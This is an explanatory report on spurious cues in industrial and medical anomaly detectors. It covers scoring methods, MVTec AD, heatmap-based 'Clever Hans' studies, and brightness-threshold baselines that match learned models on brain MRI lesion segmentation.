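# Spurious cues in industrial and medical anomaly detectors

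## How anomaly detectors work and what counts as a wrong feature

An anomaly detector is a computer model that learns what normal examples look like and gives each new example an anomaly score, a number for how unusual it is. Factories use these models to find cracked, scratched or incomplete products in camera images, and medical researchers apply them to scans to look for disease. Studies since 2020 have shown that some detectors do well in tests by responding to cues such as sensor noise, lighting, the make of scanner or a printed label instead of the defect or disease. Such a detector can fail when the camera is changed. Most of the evidence comes from benchmark datasets and simulated equipment changes, with little from working factories or hospitals.

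### Why the training images are normal

An ordinary classifier learns from labelled examples of every class it has to tell apart, so a classifier for cracked screws needs many pictures of cracked screws. These are hard to get because production lines turn out mostly good parts, and the bad ones have different defects. Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021) note in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* that defects range from thin scratches to missing components, and that images of good parts are easy to collect but specifying all the possible defects is costly. Medicine has the same difficulty, and only a specialist such as a pathologist can label the cases. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) describe the usual solution in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, which is to model the normal examples and treat whatever deviates from the model as an anomaly.

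Formally, let p(x) be the probability density of normal examples, roughly how common an example like x is among normal ones. An anomaly is any x for which p(x) ≤ τ, where τ is some small number. Nothing in this definition refers to cracks or tumours, so an image can fall in the low-density region because the part is broken or because somebody replaced a lamp.

Ruff and colleagues acknowledge that the approach runs into trouble when the normal data change, for example because of different lighting conditions or recording devices from different manufacturers. Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the data used to build a detector and the data it is later applied to. Biomedical data add a further complication because healthy people often differ from one another at least as much as they differ from patients.

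### Four ways to compute a score

Nobody knows p(x) for screws or brains, so detectors estimate it or put some kind of distance in its place. The simplest approach is to keep the normal training images and measure how far a new image x lies from the nearest of them. With stored images u₁, u₂ and so on, the score is

s(x) = minⱼ ‖x − uⱼ‖²

where ‖x − uⱼ‖² is an instruction to subtract one image from the other pixel by pixel, square every difference and add up the squares. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, study a detector of this kind under the name D2Neighbors. It uses a softened minimum, so that several near neighbours count and not only the nearest.

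Suppose a detector scores a greyscale image by summing the squared differences between its pixels and those of a stored image. Both images are 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, and are identical except for a scratch and a slight change in brightness. A scratch that changes 50 pixels by 0.5 adds 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 to the score. A barely visible brightness shift of 0.02 across all 50,176 pixels adds about 20. Squaring favours large local differences over small widespread ones, but the brightness shift still adds more because it affects about 1,000 times as many pixels.

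Reconstruction methods replace the stored images with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from the code. If r(x) is the rebuilt image, the score is the reconstruction error:

s(x) = ‖x − r(x)‖²

An autoencoder has to compress its input, because a network that could simply copy it would reproduce a defect as faithfully as everything else. If it is trained only on good bottles, it has to use its short code for whatever good bottles have in common, and ideally it then rebuilds a broken bottle badly. But Ruff and colleagues warn that such models sometimes reconstruct anomalies well, in which case the score stays low and the detector misses the defect.

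Distances between raw pixels are a crude measure of likeness, so another family of detectors first passes the image through a neural network φ that turns it into a list of numbers, its features. Training adjusts φ until the features of normal images lie close to a chosen centre c, and the score is the distance from that centre:

s(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖²

A network that mapped every image to the point c would satisfy the training objective perfectly and detect nothing, so designers add constraints or start from a network that already has useful features. The training images usually contain no defects, so the network gets no information about which departures from normal matter to the user. Which features it keeps depends on the architecture, the constraints and any earlier training.

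PatchCore, the method that Roth and colleagues introduced, works on small regions of the image. A network previously trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, turns each image into a grid of feature vectors, one per patch, and each vector takes in a little of its neighbourhood. The vectors from all the normal training images together form a memory bank M. For a new image with the set of patches P(x), the score is, before a final reweighting,

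s(x) = max over m in P(x) of ( min over n in M of ‖m − n‖ )

PatchCore finds the closest match in the bank for every patch, and the patch with the worst match determines the score of the whole image. The final reweighting raises the score somewhat when that patch's closest match is isolated from other entries in the bank.

PatchCore's memory bank gets large. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) reports 784 patches per image and about 200,000 vectors for a typical product category. PatchCore therefore keeps only a subset, chosen so that every discarded vector is close to a retained one. Roth and colleagues found that 1% of the bank performed almost as well as all of it. The 2026 paper still uses PatchCore as its baseline after five years, and *Towards Continual Visual Anomaly Detection in the Medical Domain* (2025) applies the method to medical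 images.

Taking the maximum suits small defects because one scratched patch is enough to raise the image's score, but a patch of glare may also be enough if no training image contained glare. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, show that detectors which look quite different follow the same basic steps: they extract features (some skip this step), measure distances to a template of normality, and pool the distances into one number. None of these steps uses the target property, meaning what the user wants found. That property can only influence the result through the choice of features and training images.

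### From scores to verdicts

An anomaly detector flags every example whose score is at or above a threshold. Suppose it scores images of five good parts at 10, 15, 20, 30 and 55, and images of five defective parts at 35, 60, 70, 80 and 90. With the threshold at 50, it misses the defective part at 35, so its false negative rate, the share of true anomalies it fails to flag, is 20%. It also flags the good part at 55, so its false positive rate, the share of normal examples it flags, is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 32 catches all five defective parts, but the good part at 55 is still flagged. If the threshold is raised to 58 instead, the detector no longer flags any good parts but still misses the defective part at 35.

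The better setting depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Ruff and colleagues give the example of medicine, where missing a sick patient is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary follow-up test, so a low threshold makes sense.

Researchers often compare detectors using a measure that does not depend on the threshold. The most common is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a random anomalous example scores higher than a random normal one. The ten images give 25 pairs of one defective and one good part. The defective part scores higher in every pair except one, where it scores 35 and the good part scores 55, so the AUROC is 24/25, or 0.96. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

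A detector with an AUROC of 0.96 may be less useful on a production line than its score suggests, because AUROC doesn't depend on how rare defects are. If ten parts in a thousand are defective, and the detector misses 20% of the defective parts and flags 20% of the good ones, it catches eight bad parts and raises 198 false alarms. Ruff and colleagues caution that AUROC can look too optimistic when anomalies make up a small share of the data.

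A deeper limitation, central to most of the later evidence, is that the AUROC and error rates don't show why a part received its score. Suppose the five defective parts happened to be photographed on an afternoon when the lamp was brighter, and the brightness produced their high scores while the damage contributed almost nothing. The ten scores could be the same as those above. The AUROC would still be 0.96 and both error rates would still be 20%, because all three figures depend only on the scores and the labels. Finding the source of a score requires another tool, such as the heatmaps Kauffmann and colleagues used in 2020, which are images showing how much each pixel contributed to the anomaly score.

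### MVTec AD, the standard industrial test

Checking a heatmap requires knowing where the defect is. The MVTec AD dataset, which MVTec Software published in 2019, made such checks practical. *A Review of Benchmarks for Visual Defect Detection in the Manufacturing Industry* (2023) reports that it contains 5,354 colour images in 15 product categories, with 3,629 for training and 1,725 for testing. Five categories are textures (carpet, grid, leather, tile, wood) and ten are objects (bottle, cable, capsule, hazelnut, metal nut, pill, screw, toothbrush, transistor, zipper). Every training image shows a product without defects. The test images include both good and defective products, and *Unveiling the Unseen* (2023), a survey of explainable anomaly detection, counts 73 types of defect among them. Each defective image comes with a ground-truth mask, a human annotation of the defective pixels.

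Researchers normally fit one detector per category and average the 15 AUROC values. By 2021 the best PatchCore configuration averaged 0.996, which left little room for improvement on that measure. A simpler configuration misclassified only 42 of the 1,725 test images. Roth and colleagues counted those errors at the threshold that gave the best balance of hits and false alarms, but a factory must set its threshold before most of its defects turn up. *SwinAD* (2026) still lists the dataset among the most widely used in the field, but describes Real-IAD, a newer dataset with 30 product categories, as closer to practical manufacturing.

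The masks also allow a stricter test. Roth and colleagues compared PatchCore's patch distances with the masks pixel by pixel and got an AUROC of 0.981. This is better evidence than any whole-image figure because it shows that the high distances lie mostly over the damage. It doesn't show which properties of those pixels the features respond to. A scratch changes both the shape of a surface and its finest grain, and a detector that depends only on the grain will still put its heatmap in the right place as long as the camera records the grain.

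### Clever Hans and three kinds of failure

Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was watching its trainer, who gave the answers away through involuntary body language.

Machine-learning researchers borrowed the name for cases where a model reaches a correct verdict through a spurious cue, which is a feature the model relies on that isn't the target property. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey mainly about ordinary classifiers, gives a standard example. Waterbirds usually appear in front of water, so a classifier trained to separate them from landbirds often learns the background and then misclassifies a landbird photographed by a lake.

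This account does not fully apply to anomaly detectors. The bird classifier uses the background because the background correlates with the labels in its training data, but a detector fitted only to normal images has no labels. Kauffmann and colleagues argued in 2020 that a detector's reliance on spurious cues comes mostly from its structure, which determines what its features and distance measure can register, and that more training data would not fix it. That seems right about training, but the test data still matter. For a cue to produce a high AUROC largely on its own, it has to differ between the good and the defective test images, either because the cue comes with the defect or because someone recorded the two groups differently.

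Many of these cues are acquisition artefacts, which are traces of how the data was recorded or processed, such as sensor noise, lighting, resizing or a printed label. The broader term "nuisance factor" covers any variation that should not affect the result, including harmless differences between healthy patients. Nuisance factors can impair a detector in three ways. This division is the report's own; the literature has no agreed one and uses several overlapping terms for much the same thing.

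A detector can correctly flag a defective part because of a spurious cue, such as when a cracked part gets a high anomaly score because of its background. Comparing the detector's outputs with the labels can't reveal this, since the output is correct. Finding it requires checking which pixels produced the score, or changing the data so that the cue and the defect no longer appear together.

A detector may also raise a false alarm because of a harmless change. For example, good parts may begin to score above the threshold after a technician fits a new lamp. If the lamp raises every score in the ten-image example by 45, all five good parts score above the threshold of 50 and the false positive rate is 100%. The AUROC remains 0.96 because the order of the scores has not changed. A detector can fail this way even if it never relied on a spurious cue for its correct results, since it may respond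 to both cracks and lighting. This failure is easy to notice because people have to deal with the alarms.

The third possibility is that the detector misses defects because a cue disappeared. The detector did rely on something that accompanied the defects, and new equipment or software removed it. If every score in the example is halved, the highest is 45, so the detector misses all five defective parts at a threshold of 50, although the AUROC is still 0.96. Kauffmann and colleagues produced such a case in 2024 with a change that, if anything, improved the images. These misses are hard to notice in use because few people re-examine parts that have passed. They are also easy to misinterpret, since detectors miss faint cracks for ordinary reasons. Good evidence requires recording or processing the same defects both ways and showing that the detector catches them with the cue present and misses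 them without it.

### Spurious for what purpose?

Whether a cue is spurious depends on what the user wants the detector for. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* illustrates this with pictures of birds. If the task were to sort the pictures by habitat instead of by bird, the water would be the relevant feature and the bird would be the misleading one.

The same is true of anomaly detectors, perhaps more so. A patient who moves during a brain scan can leave streaks across the image. If the detector is meant to find tumours, the streaks are noise, and a high score caused by them is a false alarm. But a program that checks image quality before a radiologist sees the scan is meant to detect those streaks, and a tumour that raised its score would be the nuisance. Kauffmann and colleagues note that checking incoming data is an established use of anomaly detection. Both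 programs could run the same autoencoder with the same formula and give this scan the same high score, which would be correct for the quality check and wrong for the tumour detector.

Ruff and colleagues find a similar split in the field's vocabulary, where "anomaly" often means the observation of interest and "outlier" means measurement error to discard, although the methods for finding the two are essentially the same. We therefore can't tell whether a heatmap that highlights the edge of an image shows a fault in the detector until someone has specified what the detector was supposed to find. On MVTec AD, the masks define this in advance. Defining it can be harder in a hospital, because a scan may show a lesion, a movement streak and the ordinary signs of age all at once, and different users will want different ones flagged.

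## Heatmaps show detectors scoring the wrong pixels, 2020 to 2021

In 2020 Kauffmann and colleagues compared the heatmaps of three anomaly detectors with the defect masks in MVTec AD. In some cases, a detector separated defective products from good ones almost perfectly, although most of its anomaly score came from undamaged parts of the image. To their knowledge, nobody had looked for the Clever Hans effect in this kind of model before. All their results come from benchmark images, not from a working factory.

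### Three detectors and two datasets

Besides MVTec AD, the researchers used MNIST-C, a set of handwritten digits altered in 15 ways, such as blurring, brightening or drawing a dotted line across the digit. The altered digits are the anomalies. A program made the alterations, so they could work out which pixels had changed and use those as the mask.

The kernel density estimator, like D2Neighbors, scores an image by a softened minimum of its squared distances to the training images. The autoencoder encodes each product image as 512 numbers. The deep one-class model scores an image by its distance from a centre in feature space. Its 4,096 features come from VGG-16, a network already trained to classify images. For the digits, Kauffmann and colleagues used smaller networks for both the autoencoder and the one-class model.

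The deep model had an advantage because it was tuned on a validation set that contained some anomalies, whereas the other two detectors had only normal images. On a scale from 0 to 100, its AUROC averaged about 88 over the 15 MVTec AD categories, against 64 for the kernel density estimator and 63 for the autoencoder. On MNIST-C the autoencoder did best, with an AUROC above 90 for 12 of the 15 alterations.

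### Passing the score back to the pixels

A detector outputs one anomaly score per image, and a heatmap divides that score among the pixels. Kauffmann and colleagues did this with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score and works backwards through the steps that produced it (pooling, then distances, then features), dividing each step's share of the score among that step's inputs.

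For the kernel density estimator, the pooling step gives each training image a share of the score. If dⱼ is the squared distance to training image j, and γ sets how sharp the softened minimum is, the share is

wⱼ = exp(−γdⱼ) / Σₖ exp(−γdₖ)

Suppose three training images are at squared distances of 98, 100 and 102. With γ = 2, the nearest one gets 98% of the score. With γ = 0.01, the shares are 34%, 33% and 33%, so the nearest image counts only slightly more than the farthest.

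The distance step then divides each training image's share among the pixels in proportion to the squared difference at each pixel. A pixel that differs by 0.4 gets four times as much as one that differs by 0.2. Each pixel's value in the heatmap is the sum of the amounts it gets from all the training images.

The autoencoder has no pooling step, so its heatmap is the squared reconstruction error at each pixel. This treats the reconstruction as fixed, but the network computes it from the whole image. A stain in one place can therefore spoil the reconstruction somewhere else, and the heatmap will then show the location of the error rather than the stain that caused it.

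The deep model needs a further stage, which works back from the features through the layers of the network. Each neuron's amount is divided among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its activity. If a neuron has received 8 units, and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they get 6 and 2. In most layers, Kauffmann and colleagues could also give positive contributions extra weight, which tends to make the heatmaps steadier. The researcher chooses how much, so the deep model's heatmaps depend partly on that choice as well as on the detector.

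### The Clever Hans score

To find the worst cases, Kauffmann and colleagues needed a number for how badly a heatmap fits its mask. They used cosine similarity. If hᵢ is the heatmap's value at pixel i, with negative values set to zero, and mᵢ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside it, then

cos(h, m) = Σᵢ hᵢmᵢ / (‖h‖ ‖m‖)

This is 1 when the heatmap is uniform inside the mask and zero elsewhere, and 0 when the two don't overlap. The Clever Hans score is the difference between detection and explanation:

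Clever Hans score = AUROC − cosine similarity

with both on a scale from 0 to 100. On toothbrushes the deep model had an AUROC of 96.4 and a Clever Hans score of 76.0, so the similarity between heatmap and mask was only 20.4. The table gives the three highest scores for each detector on MVTec AD, with the similarity worked out in the same way.

| Detector | Category | AUROC | Clever Hans score | Similarity to mask |
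|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | wood | 94.7 | 62.6 | 32.1 |
| Kernel density | grid | 71.7 | 61.4 | 10.3 |
| Kernel density | zipper | 61.4 | 53.7 | 7.7 |
| Autoencoder | bottle | 95.0 | 69.1 | 25.9 |
| Autoencoder | grid | 74.6 | 66.4 | 8.2 |
| Autoencoder | wood | 88.5 | 64.8 | 23.7 |
| Deep one-class | toothbrush | 96.4 | 76.0 | 20.4 |
| Deep one-class | screw | 86.9 | 75.3 | 11.6 |
| Deep one-class | zipper | 92.4 | 74.9 | 17.5 |

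Kauffmann and colleagues then looked at single images from these categories. In an image of wood with small perforations, the kernel density estimator's heatmap is much stronger along the natural stripes of the grain than at the holes. A bottle photographed from above has a large contamination in the middle, but the autoencoder's heatmap highlights fine details near the outside. In a third image, a zipper has come open in the centre, but the deep model's heatmap is concentrated at the sides, where the fabric meets the white background.

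The digits gave similar results. One alteration turns the inside of each stroke from white to black, leaving only the outline, yet the autoencoder's heatmap highlights the outline instead of the pixels that changed colour. All these examples were hand-picked from the worst categories, so they don't show how often heatmaps go this far wrong.

### Why the heatmaps went wrong

Each detector went wrong in its own way, and Kauffmann and colleagues looked for the reason in how it computes its score. They have a mathematical argument for the kernel density estimator, whose score is, up to a constant factor and an added constant,

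s(x) = −(1/γ) log Σⱼ exp(−γdⱼ)

Let d̄ be the average of the squared distances dⱼ. Taking it out of the sum gives

s(x) = d̄ − (1/γ) log Σⱼ exp(−γ(dⱼ − d̄))

In a space with very many dimensions, such as the space of all images of a given size, the distances from one point to many others tend to be nearly equal. If every γ(dⱼ − d̄) is close to zero, we can replace exp(−t) with 1 − t. The deviations from the average add up to zero, so the sum comes to N, the number of training images, and

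s(x) ≈ d̄ − log(N)/γ

The average squared distance from x to a set of points equals its squared distance to their mean, plus a term for how spread out the set is, which doesn't depend on x. So

s(x) ≈ ‖x − μ‖² + constant

where μ is the pixel-by-pixel average of the training images. The detector was supposed to compare a board with the most similar good boards, but in effect it compares it with an average of all of them. Stripes fall in different places on different boards and mostly disappear from the average, so even a perfect board differs from it along every stripe.

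The approximation needs a small γ as well as many dimensions. In the earlier example, all three distances were within 2% of their average, but with γ = 2 the nearest image still accounted for nearly the whole score. Kauffmann and colleagues chose the γ that made held-out normal images most probable, which doesn't guarantee that it was small enough. However, their AUROC figures fit the argument independently of the heatmaps. On digits altered by glass blur or motion blur, the kernel density estimator's AUROC was about 8, so in 92% of pairs the detector rated the blurred digit more normal than the clean one. Blurring makes a digit more like a smooth average, so we'd expect roughly this result from a detector that measures distance to the mean.

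Informally, an anomaly can push the autoencoder's reconstruction far from any real image, and then the difference between input and reconstruction has little to do with what is unusual about the input. The bottle shows a milder form of this problem, since the contamination was apparently easier to reconstruct than some normal patterns near the edge.

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the deep model's error to its features. A network trained to classify images learns to ignore many differences within a class. If a defect is one of those differences, the features will barely represent it. This explanation seems plausible for the zipper, but they did not test whether other features would move the heatmap to the opening.

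### Averaging the three detectors

If each detector misses different anomalies, a combination might miss fewer. Kauffmann and colleagues rescaled the three scores so that each had mean 0 and variance 1 on the training images, then averaged them. They think of this as a soft version of a logical "or", where an image's combined score is high if any of the three scores is high.

Across the MVTec AD categories, the averaged model had a lower AUROC than the deep model alone, but also a lower Clever Hans score. Kauffmann and colleagues rank it first on the two scores together. They expect it to generalise better because its heatmaps cover a wider range of features and overlap the defects more often, but they acknowledge that the heatmaps are still relatively far from the masks.

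The Clever Hans score is a poor basis for this ranking. AUROC is one of its two terms, so if a combination's AUROC falls five points and its heatmaps fit as well as before, its score also falls five points, which looks like an improvement. The claim about generalisation needed a test with changed images, such as the same products under a different lamp, but the study has none. It does show that the model with the best AUROC didn't have the lowest Clever Hans score.

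### Watermarks in photographs of horses

Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues found a different kind of spurious cue in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2021), using a detector whose heatmap needs no backward pass. Their method, Fully Convolutional Data Description (FCDD), turns an image into a coarse grid of numbers, each computed from only a limited window of the image. The anomaly score is the sum of the grid, so the grid shows which regions produced the score. FCDD then enlarges and blurs the grid to make a full-size heatmap.

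Unlike the three detectors above, FCDD learns to produce low grid values for normal images and high values for a second set of images that serve as anomalies. This second set can be a large collection of unrelated photographs or, for MVTec AD, pictures of good products with random coloured blobs pasted in.

Liznerski and colleagues used photographs from PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of everyday scenes, for the Clever Hans experiment. Earlier work had shown that about a fifth of its horse pictures carry a watermark in the lower left corner, and that an ordinary classifier used it to recognise horses. They trained FCDD with the horses as anomalies and ImageNet photographs as normal images, so a sound detector should have highlighted the horses. In some pictures the watermark scored high and the rest of the image low. In others the highest scores fell on bars and fences, since many of the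 horses were jumping or standing in enclosures.

None of these are industrial or medical images. Liznerski and colleagues relied on the heatmaps alone here, and did not remove the watermarks to see whether the scores fell. An earlier version of the paper, from 2020, includes a more direct test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Each detector treated one class, such as ships, as normal and had to flag the other nine. Blacking out the centre of every training image lowered the average AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.86, and blacking out the border instead lowered it to 0.85. The detectors could evidently use backgrounds such as water for much of the detection.

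The same two versions also show how easy it is to misread heatmaps. In 2020 Liznerski and colleagues thought that more auxiliary anomalies shifted a ship detector's heatmaps towards the background. In the 2021 version, which used a larger network and airplanes as the normal class, more auxiliary anomalies seemed to concentrate the heatmaps on the main object.

### The model or the data?

Kauffmann and colleagues blame the structure of the detector and suggest less rigid models as the long-term remedy. Liznerski and colleagues trace the watermark problem to the training pictures, which contained nothing to show that the watermark would be useless later. They propose cleaning or extending the data.

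We think the two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the detectors were trained differently. The training set in the horse experiment included horses labelled as anomalies, and the watermark helped to predict that label, much as water helps the bird classifier. A detector fitted only to good zippers has no such labels, so any preference for the edge of the fabric has to come from its features or its distance measure. Because the horse detector trained on labelled anomalies, it is at best a borderline anomaly detector.

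The distinction still matters in industry, because a factory may train a detector to separate good products from ones with artificial defects, such as coloured blobs. The detector could then depend on something peculiar to the blobs, like their sharp edges. That would be a problem in the data even though nobody had collected a real defect.

Neither study kept the detector fixed and changed the data, which would separate the two explanations. Kauffmann and colleagues came closest by running three detectors on the same images. They point out that different categories top the three lists, which suggests that the model matters. But wood and grid appear for both the kernel density estimator and the autoencoder, and zipper for both the kernel density estimator and the deep model. So some products seem to cause problems for more than one type of detector.

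### Can a misplaced heatmap prove a spurious cue?

The case for a widespread Clever Hans effect depends heavily on an odd score that Kauffmann and colleagues invented. It takes a detector's AUROC, which measures how well the detector ranks images, and subtracts the similarity between its heatmap and the defect mask. An AUROC of 50 means chance, but the similarity has no such reference point, so the difference has none either. If a defect covers 1% of the image, a useless detector with an AUROC of 50 and a uniform heatmap gets a Clever Hans score of 40, because the similarity is √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 on the 0-to-100 scale.

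This problem occurs in practice. The kernel density estimator's third-highest score on MNIST-C was 31.0, for digits with spatter on them. Its AUROC on those digits was 44.5, which is worse than chance, so it can hardly have succeeded by using the wrong features.

Coarse heatmaps also score badly. A heatmap that is uniform over a region containing the defect but 16 times as large has a similarity of √(1/16) = 0.25. Even though this heatmap covers the defect, a perfect detector that produced it would get a Clever Hans score of 75, about the same as the deep model on toothbrushes.

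Liznerski and colleagues used pixel-level AUROC to measure how well heatmaps agreed with the MVTec AD masks. When they widened the window behind each grid value from 53 to 243 pixels, agreement dropped from 0.88 to 0.75. On CIFAR-10, widening the window to cover the whole image lowered detection performance only from 0.93 to 0.92. Changing the blur they applied when enlarging the grid moved agreement on MVTec AD between 0.86 and 0.92, although this blur does not affect the anomaly score.

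A cue spread thinly across an image can cause the opposite error. In the earlier example, a scratch adds 12.5 to the score and a slight brightening adds about 20, so more than half of the score comes from the lighting. But each scratched pixel gets 0.25 in the heatmap, while each of the other 50,000 or so gets 0.0004. The scratch therefore stands out, the heatmap's similarity to the scratch mask is above 0.99, and the Clever Hans score would be close to zero for a detector with perfect AUROC. The later frequency analysis tested for cues in fine image noise, which can be just as hard to see on a heatmap.

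Perhaps the most serious difficulty is that a heatmap shows what contributes to the score of one image, whereas the AUROC depends on differences in score between images. Suppose the edge of the fabric adds 80 to the score of every zipper, and an opening adds another 20. The heatmap of an open zipper will give the edge 80% of the total. But the edge raises every score equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking, and only the opening separates open zippers from good ones. To check whether the edge affects the ranking, a researcher would have to compare the heatmaps of good and defective zippers, or crop the edge and compute the scores again.

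The heatmaps are good evidence that irrelevant pixels raise the scores, which puts the detector at risk of false alarms if those pixels change. They are much weaker evidence that the detector uses those pixels to find defects.

### Cues that nobody suspects

Researchers have tested heatmaps more directly on ordinary classifiers, by planting a spurious cue and checking whether anyone can find it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, such as hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

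They then tested whether the classifier had learned to rely on the cue. They counted it as reliant if adding the cue to an image from another class changed its prediction to the chosen class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if that rate was below 10% for every cue. This test doesn't involve heatmaps, so it provides an independent result to compare them with.

When an image contained the tag and the classifier relied on it, heatmaps from four common methods tended to highlight it. On the hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal heatmap was between 0.65 and 0.81, on a scale where identical images score 1 and unrelated ones nearly 0. But heatmaps from normal classifiers highlighted the tag too. For the dog photographs, one method scored 0.79 when the classifier relied on the tag and 0.77 when it didn't. With the blurred background, heatmaps from all four methods barely showed the reliance.

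A user who doesn't suspect a tag may only look at images without one, so Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps on clean images from classifiers that relied on the tag and from normal ones. They concluded that the heatmaps would not reliably warn the user, but their figures are less clear-cut. On the hand X-rays, three of the four methods had a similarity between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb, so the heatmaps did differ. However, a user normally has only one classifier and nothing to compare it with.

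They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Among those who had not heard about possible spurious cues, the median rating for a classifier that relied on one was 4 without any explanation and 3 with heatmaps. The heatmaps seem to have made people a little more doubtful without leading them to reject the classifier. Among participants who knew what to look for, the median with heatmaps was still 3. It fell to 2 only with a method that measures how strongly a classifier depends on a concept the user names.

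*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a measure for comparing how well different types of explanation reveal them. It also notes that the field has no generally agreed way to evaluate explanations, which makes the dispute hard to settle.

It is uncertain how far this applies to anomaly detectors, because Adebayo and colleagues tested classifiers and did not include layer-wise relevance propagation among their four heatmap methods. An inspector with a defect mask also has an advantage over their participants, because they can see that the heatmap of an open zipper is bright at the fabric edge instead of the defect without having suspected the edge in advance. But this works only for visible cues away from the defect, and only on annotated images.

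## Simple rules that match complex detectors in brain scans and sensor data, 2021 to 2025

Researchers can check a detector without a heatmap by running a very simple rule, such as "flag every bright pixel", on the same test. If the rule scores as well as a detector that has supposedly learned normal anatomy, the test can't show that the detector learned any anatomy.

A tie does not prove that the detector works like the rule, since two methods can get equal scores by flagging different pixels. A detector that beats the rule may still depend on some other cue that nobody wrote a rule for. The comparison only shows whether the test score counts as evidence for the detector, and for anomaly detectors in brain scans, the score often didn't.

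### Why lesions are bright on FLAIR scans

On a T2-weighted magnetic resonance (MRI) image of the brain, watery tissue is bright. Damaged tissue usually holds extra water, so lesions stand out, but so does the fluid that fills the brain's cavities and folds. A FLAIR scan (fluid-attenuated inversion recovery) makes this fluid dark while lesions stay bright. The scanner inverts the signal, then measures it when the signal from free fluid passes through zero. Lesions from multiple sclerosis, a disease that damages the insulation of nerve fibres, are brighter on FLAIR than the tissue around them, and tumours usually are too.

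An autoencoder trained on healthy brains should rebuild a lesion as healthy tissue, but it often blurs the whole image. *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (2025), a review, attributes this blurring in early models to very strong compression. Blurring roughly averages each pixel with its neighbours, so a small bright spot comes out too dark and gets a large error, whether it is diseased or healthy.

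In the extreme case, the rebuilt image has the same brightness c everywhere. The error at a pixel of brightness x is then |x − c|, which increases with brightness above c. If the researcher also discards every error where the scan is darker than the reconstruction, the remaining pixels rank exactly by brightness, so thresholding the autoencoder's error is equivalent to thresholding the scan's brightness. Real reconstructions fall between a uniform image and a perfect copy.

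### Seventeen learned methods and one threshold

Baur, Denner and colleagues (2020), in *Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Segmentation in Brain MR Images*, ran the first large comparison under equal conditions. It covered 17 combinations of model and scoring method and used the same network design wherever possible. They trained the models on scans of 110 healthy people and tested them on scans of patients with multiple sclerosis or brain tumours.

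They measured how well the flagged pixels overlapped the ground-truth mask with the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × (pixels both flagged and in the mask) / (pixels flagged + pixels in the mask)

If a lesion covers 100 pixels and the detector flags 150, of which 75 are right, Dice is 150/250, or 0.6. Perfect overlap gives 1. AUROC penalizes false alarms much less here because nearly all pixels are healthy. On the main set of multiple sclerosis scans, a plain autoencoder had a pixel-level AUROC of 0.918, but its Dice was only 0.389 at the best possible threshold.

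A restoration method achieved the highest Dice score on those scans, 0.501. It alters a scan step by step until the model rates it as a plausible healthy brain, then compares the result with the original scan. Autoencoders whose code keeps the spatial layout of the image were among the worst performers. They reproduced their input very well, including the lesions.

Baur and colleagues also found that on the tumour scans, models with larger errors on healthy tissue tended to segment tumours better. This would be odd if the detectors relied on a detailed representation of healthy anatomy. Their explanation is that a model that reconstructs brains well also reconstructs tumours well, while a poor one replaces the tumour with a crude version of healthy tissue. For multiple sclerosis, they kept only the positive errors, where the scan is brighter than the reconstruction, because they knew the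 lesions would be bright. That choice brings a detector closer to the threshold described above.

Meissen, Kaissis and Rueckert (2021), in *Challenging Current Semi-Supervised Anomaly Segmentation Methods for Brain MRI*, then tried the threshold by itself, without any training. They evened out the contrast of each FLAIR scan with histogram equalisation, which replaces a pixel's brightness with roughly its rank among all the brain's pixels. They then marked everything above a threshold and dropped connected patches smaller than 20 voxels (three-dimensional pixels).

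The table lists its Dice score beside that of the best learned model in each comparison. The first two rows cover most of the brain at low resolution, and the other three cover four slices at higher resolution.

| Test scans | Brightness threshold | Best learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis, Ljubljana | 0.374 | 0.333 |
| Multiple sclerosis, 2015 challenge | 0.431 | 0.342 |
| Tumours | 0.738 | 0.759 |
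| Multiple sclerosis, Ljubljana (four slices) | 0.613 | 0.465 |
| White matter hyperintensities | 0.557 | 0.441 |

The learned model in the last three rows is a transformer, a more elaborate network that estimates how probable each part of the scan is. It beat the threshold only on tumours. White matter hyperintensities are bright patches deep in the brain.

The comparison in the table is rougher than it looks. Meissen and colleagues copied the learned models' figures from the original papers, because the training scans for the first two rows were not public. The transformer had been tested on slightly different scans, including an older version of the tumour set. The rule's lead in the first two rows also nearly disappears when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds (0.271 against 0.275, and 0.262 against 0.255). The rule seems to have matched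 the learned models, but it is less clear that it beat them.

The Dice scores are also calculated with the threshold that works best on the test scans. When Baur and colleagues instead chose the threshold using scans from three separate patients, the best model on the Ljubljana scans had an average Dice score of about 0.2 per patient. Meissen and colleagues don't report a score for their rule with a threshold chosen on separate patients.

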